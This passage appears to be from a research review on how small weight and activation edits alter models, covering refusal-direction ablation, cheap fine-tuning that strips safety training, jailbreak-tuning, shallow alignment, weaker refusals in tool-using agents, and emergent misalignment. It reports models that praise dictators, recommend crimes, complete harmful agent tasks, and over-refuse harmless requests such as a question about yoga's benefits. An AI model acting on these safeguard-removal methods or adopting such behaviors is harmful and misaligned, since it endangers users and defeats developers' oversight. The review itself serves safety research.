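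(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the other factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. If both models have moved only a little from the same starting point, that distance is small, so the bound is small too.

Editing one task without disturbing the others also assumes that their task vectors are nearly orthogonal, or at right angles, so that moving the model along one barely moves it along another. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Task vectors often have cosines close to 0, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with a billion dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two random ones typically have a cosine of around 0.00003. The damage that editing task A does to task B also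 depends on how sensitive the network's performance on B is to a change along τ_A, which the angle doesn't measure.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared tasks by their effects on behavior, recording how fine-tuning changed the scores a model gives to matches between images and written labels. For different tasks in the same model, these changes had an average cosine of 0.227, and for two remote-sensing tasks it was 0.573. Damirchi and colleagues tried to reduce such overlap by splitting each task vector into a part shared with other tasks and a part unique to that task. Subtracting only the part unique to toxic text cut a language model's toxicity by 47 percent on one benchmark and preserved its general knowledge, whereas subtracting the whole vector made the model worse at general tasks.

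### Subtracting skills from a robot

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, audited negation in a simulated robot. The robot's policy was a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. It had about 1.4 billion weights and could perform ten tabletop skills, such as opening a drawer.

For each skill, Wang and colleagues took an expert model fine-tuned on that skill alone, computed its task vector and subtracted it from the policy. They then ran the edited policy on all ten skills, with 20 trials of each. Full trials matter because a slightly wrong movement changes what the robot sees next, so errors can build up.

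The ten edits had three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Skills | Target skill after the edit | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly selective suppression | 5 | 15% success or less | Kept 57.8% of their normal success on average |
| Resistance | 3 | 100% success for two skills, 30% for one | Varied |
| Collapse | 2 | 0% success | Collapsed too |

The direction of the edit mattered. In an early test, a random edit of the same size reduced success on the target skill by only about 25 percent.

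For each of the five skills they could suppress, Wang and colleagues then chose the best edit strength and tested it from starting positions they had not used to choose it. Every target skill failed in all 20 trials. The other skills kept 52 percent of their normal success on average, ranging from 78 percent for one edit to 4 percent for another. Four of the five edits reduced the success of at least one unrelated skill to zero.

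The angles between the task vectors did not predict this damage. Their average cosine was only 0.011. Across four collections of tasks, the average cosines were almost identical, yet the success rate on other skills after an edit ranged from 5.8 to 61.7 percent. Combining edits did more damage. Subtracting two skills at once reduced the success rate on the skills meant to be kept to 10 percent, and subtracting three or more left a policy that could do nothing.

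Some methods that require more computation did less damage to other skills. For one target skill, negation reduced success on the other nine from 93.3 to 73.9 percent. Training the policy to unlearn that skill while also training it on the others left their success rate at 88.3 percent, although a similar method left it at only 66.1 percent. Retraining without the skill gave 95.6 percent.

Negation also did not erase the skill it suppressed. Wang and colleagues retrained one edited policy on the suppressed skill and compared it with a model that had never learned it. After 250 training steps, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the other model in none. The edited policy's weights evidently still held most of what the skill required, although the researchers tested only one skill in one training run.

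### Strength and precision

An edit trained for a particular effect may still be imprecise. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used TinyLoRA to make a simulated robot with a 7-billion-weight policy carry objects higher. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect, and increasing activations associated with "up" either failed to raise the objects on the training tasks or stopped the robot from completing those tasks.

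Tcheng and Zhu trained adapters on two tasks, rewarding height and penalizing success rates below 90 percent. The strongest adapter, with 256 trained numbers, raised objects by about 120 millimeters on one task and 135 on the other, and the robot still succeeded 92 percent of the time. Average success on eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96 to 24 percent, a drop that testing only the two training tasks would have missed.

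Weakening the edit recovered much of the lost success on other tasks. The change to the weights is proportional to the trained numbers, so multiplying them by a fraction weakens it without retraining. One adapter, also with 256 numbers, raised objects by 65 millimeters and cut success on the other tasks to 54 percent. At 60 percent of its original strength, it still raised objects by 32 millimeters, and success on the other tasks returned to 93 percent.

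Adapters with more adjustable numbers were generally more precise as well. Tcheng and Zhu compared adapters trained by reinforcement learning after weakening each one until the success rate on the other tasks was 90 percent. At that level, the adapter with 256 numbers produced more than ten times as much extra height, relative to the robot's normal variation, as the one with 8. They trained each adapter only once, and one with 384 numbers did slightly worse than the one with 256. Still, the smallest change that produces an effect may disrupt other tasks more than a somewhat larger one.

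## Why is safety fine-tuning so cheap to remove?

Removing a chat model's refusals takes very little work and usually does far less damage to its other abilities than subtracting a skill from a simulated robot, which often ruined several other skills. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* points out that a developer may use thousands or even millions of examples to make a model safe, but a handful of bad ones can undo most of the effect.

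### What removal has cost

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its 70-billion-weight version was the most capable open-weight model available. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes how an adapter trained for less than $200 removed nearly all of the chat version's refusals. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused 5. The effect extended to copyright requests, a category missing from the training data. Scores on both MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) rose by about a percentage point. The researchers kept their data and exact methods private.

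The GPT-3.5 Turbo result from the same year cost less than $0.20 and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In 2024, a method that needed no training brought the cost for an open-weight model with 70 billion weights below $5. The models, methods and thoroughness of the removal differed, so these figures don't show a price trend, but all are tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

AI companies responded by screening the data that customers upload for fine-tuning. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got past this screening in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a study led by the research organization FAR.AI. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, and jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning that makes a model unusually susceptible to one. The team tested five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three Google Gemini models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and two open-weight models,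 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

The jailbreak-tuning experiments used StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests in six categories, to measure harmfulness. A judge model records whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, which gives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). Models trained with the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning consistently scored near the maximum, and in several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

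Jailbreak prompts tend to make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant, so Murphy and colleagues tested whether jailbreak-tuning also reduces a model's ability. Three of four OpenAI models did about as well on MMLU after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. They conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases an equally capable "evil twin". The evidence doesn't fully support this, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and doesn't show whether a model can still carry out a long project, and a specific, convincing answer can be wrong. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning will close this route to its own models, but open-weight models can still be fine-tuned.

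### A direction that controls refusal

The $5 method came out of research on how refusal works. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave them a direction in activation space. When they removed that direction from the activations as the models ran, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

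The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing a model's weights. The change to each affected matrix has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, and it left most abilities intact. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, the math problems from the TinyLoRA experiments. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and the other models' scores on that test fell too. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

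Later work found the same thing in other settings. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing a direction derived from English prompts cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 99 to 2 percent, while its MMLU score fell by only half a point. The paper also finds that the direction works across languages.

Still, the direction was not the only influence on refusal. The edited 70B Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent of the requests in a standard test with its default system prompt, and to 62.9 percent without it. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. It could be refusal itself, or something like harm or danger that leads to refusal.

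### Is refusal one-dimensional?

Several papers from 2026 argue that a single direction is too simple a picture of refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They count one direction as enough if adding it produces the behavior, removing it suppresses the behavior, and using more directions helps very little. Refusal of harmful requests met this standard in both models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They also found several distinct directions that worked about equally well.

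The result was different for "refusal in general contexts", where a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about nuclear fission, because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. Even five directions together could not control this behavior. Removing them had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

This second result is less of a challenge to Arditi and colleagues than it may appear. A model that refuses on command is following instructions, so suppressing the refusal may require damaging its ability to follow instructions in general. Wang and colleagues also calculated their directions with three standard techniques, and the failure of those directions doesn't rule out a better set of five.

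Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, lacked necessary information or asked for things the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosines between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, though the style of the refusals varied. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

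Steering vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect, apparently because they act through mostly the same connections inside a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of steering vectors through three small models and found that about 10 percent of a model's internal connections accounted for 85 percent of the effect. In two of the models, they also compared vectors made by different methods. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through overlapped by about 90 percent or more.

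A single direction can be enough to disable a behavior even if it is only part of what produces that behavior. An attacker can therefore ignore the rest of the structure, but a developer who wants to protect refusals cannot, because guarding one direction would leave others that work just as well for the attacker.

The structure also matters for repairing over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe request that resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to translate a sentence because it mentions a dangerous chemical. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that the over-refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent but reduced over-refusal by less. Steering each task separately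 eliminated over-refusal and did less damage to the refusals the developer wanted to keep. The experiments covered only one model.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) appears not to replicate the original result. Removing the direction reduced refusals in three of five models but increased them in the other two, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. The choice of direction may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta, Saha and colleagues chose their directions by a different rule, and four of the five failed a check that Arditi and colleagues had used to reject directions that disturb ordinary answers.

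### Safety in the first few words

Another explanation starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

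Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but only 2.1 percent when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how a sentence like that continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the opening more likely.

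Qi and colleagues measured how far safety training had changed the model at each position in an answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token, w:

D = Σ p_safe(w) ln[p_safe(w) / p_base(w)]

D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose safety training raises the probability of a refusal at the first token from 10 to 96 percent. If refusing and complying are the only options, D is about 2.05. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safe version might continue it with a probability of 88 percent and the base version with 90 percent, which makes D about 0.002. In the real measurements, D was also large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterward.

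A model like this has little protection once a harmful answer has begun. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that the safety-trained model would continue it rose quickly from near zero to more than half.

Ordinary training methods are likely to make a model safer mainly in the first few tokens of its response. Supervised fine-tuning data contains few examples of answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse, because people rarely write answers that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at the start almost never produces harmful text later in the response, so it is almost never penalized for doing so. Similarly, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens and predictions at later positions remain close to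 those of the base model.

Developers can train for deeper alignment, however. Qi and colleagues did so with example responses that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering the training examples raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports changes that last throughout the response. These results suggest that shallow alignment results from common training methods, so a model trained differently may not have it. They don't show that deeper alignment would survive if someone retrained the weights.

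The two explanations fit together. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction around the point where the request ends and the answer begins, which is also where safety training has its largest effect on the output. If a change blocks refusal there, the model continues as it learned to in pretraining.

### Why further training reverses it

Fine-tuning attacks also change the early tokens of a response most. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat initially gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of harmful requests. That rose to 22.4 percent after two updates to its weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

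Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how this happens. Let S be the probability that the model gives a safe answer. If each answer is treated as a single choice, and a change learned on one prompt carries over fully to others, their equation reduces to:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

The drive is the pull of the new training data. It is positive if the data resembles the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The rebound comes from the model's own habits:

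rebound = −S × C_safe + (1 − S) × C_unsafe

Each C measures how concentrated the answers are by summing the squared probabilities of the possible openings. It equals 1 if every answer opens the same way and 0.1 if ten openings are equally common. The rebound happens because each update raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of the responses the model is currently most likely to give. If the model nearly always refuses in the same words, those words lose the most probability.

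On this theory, refusals that nearly always open the same way are especially easy to train away. For example, Gemma 7B's chat model gave safe answers to about 98 percent of harmful requests and opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time, which makes C_safe about 0.94. If its unsafe answers were spread evenly over ten openings, the rebound would be about −0.91. Spreading the refusals over ten openings as well would shrink it to about −0.10.

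The factor S(1 − S) is largest when S is one half, so the theory predicts that change is slow at first, rapid in the middle and slow again at the end. The Llama 2 figures follow that pattern, but a single run is weak evidence, and the theory simplifies how updates spread.

Huang and colleagues also predict that a model that has lost its alignment will regain it faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training leaves a trace. Their experiments on safety and two other behaviors supported this prediction. The robot that quickly relearned a suppressed skill showed a similar effect. Faster relearning helps an honest operator who wants to repair a damaged model, but someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them.

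### Losing safeguards by accident

The same theory helps explain how harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Answers to ordinary requests rarely open with a refusal. They open helpfully, as harmful answers do, so training on them can make refusals less likely even if nothing in the data concerns harm. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* suggested two other causes: the model may forget earlier training as it learns new material, and being helpful may conflict with being harmless. The paper illustrates the danger with a tutoring chatbot for high school students, whose developer trusts the original safeguards and doesn't test them again.

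*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines what changes inside 138 models fine-tuned on harmless datasets, most built from seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers took a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, from each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Reading activations at the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most of the harmful requests.

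The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last marker before the answer, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk. It had shrunk most in the models whose refusals had weakened most, with a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Fine-tuning had left the information about harm in place but weakened its connection to the decision to refuse.

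*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that, partway through a harmful answer, the text the model was writing gave only a faint signal of harm. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's activations at that marker gave a clear signal. Developers could use such signals to detect harmful answers if they still control how the model runs.

Weaker refusals, though, are not by themselves a sign of emergent misalignment.

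### From chat to agents

Agents can send email, move money and edit files, so an agent that fails to refuse can do more damage than a model that only writes harmful text. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) tested whether removing the refusal direction also works on agents, using simulated tools and 28 harmful tasks, such as bribing an official. With the direction removed, the 70B model refused or failed only 2 of the 28 tasks. Its performance on harmless tasks fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

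More surprisingly, the unmodified model refused all 28 requests in chat, but with tools it completed 18 of the tasks and refused only 7. Safety training had produced much less refusal behavior in the agent than in chat, so there was less to remove. The test was small, and for some tasks the only evidence of success was the agent's own report.

Newer and larger experiments point the same way. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as conversation and as tasks to perform with tools. Refusal rates fell in all eight, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. These five models cover the range:

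| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |

The exact gaps depend partly on the scoring, because a judge model scored the conversations while a program checked the agents' tool calls. When the researchers tested possible causes separately, telling a model that it was an agent made little difference, but making the relevant tools visible lowered refusals in every model, even when the instructions asked for a conversational reply.

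Here too the activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models needed a much stronger signal of harm before they refused to use a tool. Where the researchers could compare them, weakening the refusal direction also disrupted refusals with tools sooner than refusals in conversation, so an edit too weak to change how a model chats could still change what it does as an agent.

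*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on harmless agent tasks, such as navigating websites, made them better at those tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful ones. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its own workflows and then tests it only in chat could miss this change.

Gupta and colleagues found that strengthening the refusal direction in models with tools nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also blocked harmless tool use or made the output worse. Under ordinary prompting, each of the five models they tested made unsafe calls on between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. Activity along the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring that activity to its level in chat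 prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

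## Can a small change give a model new aims of its own?

Users supplied every harmful task in the experiments on agents, but in emergent misalignment the harmful idea comes from the model. For example, after fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

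*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning must increase harmful behavior on questions outside the training topic, the harmful content must also lie outside that topic, and a loss of ability must not explain the change. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives more bad medical advice doesn't qualify. The third condition is needed because a few bad answers may only mean that fine-tuning made the model less competent.

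Meeting these conditions would show that a model's behavior had changed, but not that it had a new aim. A model with an aim would work toward the same end over many steps, try another route when one failed, and accept doing worse at its assigned task if the task conflicted with that end.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

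The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers chose the eight after seeing which ones produced interesting behavior. The 6 percent rate is therefore a better guide to how far the effect spread, though neither rate measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

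The most informative control used the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version produced little broad misalignment, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The security flaws alone therefore can't explain the result. The difference seems to come from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

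Other experiments show that emergent misalignment and lost refusals can occur separately. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice made it give harmful answers to harmless questions but did little to change its responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

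### Small adapters and steering vectors

A very small change can cause emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 by training models on three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. It appeared in models with fewer than a billion weights, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. For a model with 14 billion weights, such an adapter has on the order of 10,000 numbers, roughly a millionth of the model's size. Another replication from that year, *emergent misalignment on a budget*, produced the effect in a 32-billion-weight coding model by training an adapter on one layer.

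Soligo and colleagues then looked for a common cause in the models' activations. They took a direction from a model with a rank-1 adapter and added it to the original model's activations, and the original model began to give misaligned answers. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment in two other fine-tuned versions. All of these models started from the same chat model, so some similarity was likely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a harder test, moving a direction between two models that shared only their pretraining. The direction had a weak effect in the second model, raising misaligned answers to 2.8 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions.

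Small adapters may be more likely to cause broad misalignment than larger changes. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time with a rank-32 adapter, but only 0.3 percent of the time when they trained every weight on the same data. They argue that a full update has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, while an adapter can fit the examples more easily by shifting the model toward a generally bad character. The pattern depends on the data, however, because training every weight on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 19 percent of the time.

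Some steering vectors make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features, each with its own direction. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest a "toxic persona" (a persona is a character the model can adopt). Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of misaligned versions made them behave better.

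In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. That feature was exceptional, and only a fifth of the features they selected had any such effect. In the other three models, the selected features produced average rates of 2 to 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent or less for random features.

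*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes a similar claim, but Cao, Lou and colleagues tested it differently. They measured how fine-tuning on insecure code changed a model's activations, then added the average change to the original model's activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, this raised the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 1.6 to 57.5 percent, compared with 21.7 percent after fine-tuning. The method also increased harmful answers in the five other models tested. But both benchmarks in the study consist of harmful requests, so the results show that the steered models obeyed harmful users, which can also happen when the refusal direction is removed.

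### A persona found before fine-tuning

Researchers usually find these directions in models that are already misaligned, so a direction may reflect the misalignment without having helped cause it. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that text back through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The text was identical, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this with 12 pairs of descriptions gave a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

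Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and measured how closely the four subspaces matched. For two subspaces with k dimensions each, the overlap is

overlap = (1/k)(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ)

where each θ is an angle between a direction in one subspace and its closest counterpart in the other. Identical subspaces score 1, and two random ones score about 4/5,120, or 0.0008. The average for the four topics was 0.513, equivalent to angles of about 45 degrees. Much of the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker was therefore common to all four. The shared part also had little overlap with directions for writing style (0.182) or topic (0.097).

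To test whether misalignment depends on this subspace, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. If h is the model's activations at one layer and the columns of U are the subspace's directions, the edit is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. Each experiment had its own control:

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers | Control |
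|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data, subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Fine-tuning on bad data, subspace removed from weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added to activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

The rate rose with the strength of the injection, from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering questions, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The subspace thus appears to matter more for acquiring the behavior than for expressing it, although removing it after fine-tuning may just be a weaker intervention.

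Three attempts to repair the weights after training failed. One subtracted the persona part of the weight change, much as task arithmetic subtracts a task vector, but that part made up only 0.3 percent of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Another edit was meant to clear the subspace from the matrices that write to it. The model still became misaligned at the same injection strength as before, and about 97 percent of the persona directions that Nadaf re-extracted lay within that subspace. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so a better method might still work. The tests also measured only the probabilities of fixed answers and did not have the models generate new ones.

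Removing the subspace prevented misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the behavior in its training data, and its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the edit removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character. The results also come from one model with 14 billion weights, and they don't reproduce an important part of the original finding. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

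### Do misaligned models share a circuit?

If different kinds of bad advice bring out the same character, they might do so through the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for such parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They copied the output of each of 368 heads from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this shifted the original model's activations toward misalignment.

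Three heads ranked among the top five in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Swapping their outputs between models recovered an average of 59 to 119 percent of the heads' usual effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence for common components in one small model, but the final tests used only nine questions, and considerable misalignment remained after the replacement. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found a similar pattern in weights. Deleting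 weights linked to one harmful topic often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on another.

### A pre-existing character or a by-product?

There are two main explanations for why narrow training has such broad effects. On one reading, the model already represents many kinds of author, and bad examples are evidence that it should write as a bad one. The change selects a character that was already available. On the other, training adjusts whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behavior. The readings make different predictions:

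| Test | Pre-existing character | By-product of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The first training step | Already favors broad misalignment when the data implies bad intent | No special link to intent |
| Removing the persona subspace during training | Prevents broad misalignment | Leaves other routes to it |
| Spreading the same amount of bad data over more topics | More misalignment, since the evidence about the author is stronger | No extra effect, or a weaker one |
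| Giving an innocent reason for the same flawed code | Much less misalignment | About the same amount |

Nadaf concludes that the evidence favors a pre-existing character. The removal experiment supports this most strongly, and the other tests are less decisive. In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than the first step on educational code did. However, the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that both datasets shared, and ordinary chat data had a stronger effect than either. Training one model on bad data from four topics made misaligned answers more probable than combining four separately trained adapters did. But when a judge model graded actual answers, the four-topic model's misalignment rate of 26.9 percent was not reliably higher than the single-topic average of 15.4 percent.

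Reinforcement learning gives a separate reason to think the character already existed in the model. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers, the model became broadly misaligned. The grader's scores carry so little information that they are unlikely to have taught the model a whole new personality. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

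The origin of the character is less clear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their misalignment features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on model-written questions and answers based on the same material did. Pretraining may have taught the models about villains, but getting a model to behave like a villain seems to require training data closer to an assistant's answers.

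Some evidence supports the view that broad misalignment is a by-product of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. On average, affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. This suggests that the models didn't need the broad change to learn the task, but it doesn't rule out that continued training gradually brings out a pre-existing character.

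Results from steering during training also complicate the idea of a single persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24 to 50 percent in a smaller one. Steering with random directions caused no increase. Nadaf's method sets activity along the persona directions to zero, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's pushes it below zero, and training may compensate for the push. A developer who tries to steer a model away from misalignment during training could therefore make it more misaligned.

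Domingues and colleagues provide a further reason to doubt that there is just one bad character. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behavior, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that every scored answer became harmful. Fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions often behaved differently. In the typical pair, the largest gap on a single behavior was 0.28, four times the gap expected from measurement noise. A change may select from several bad characters, or from traits that can vary separately.

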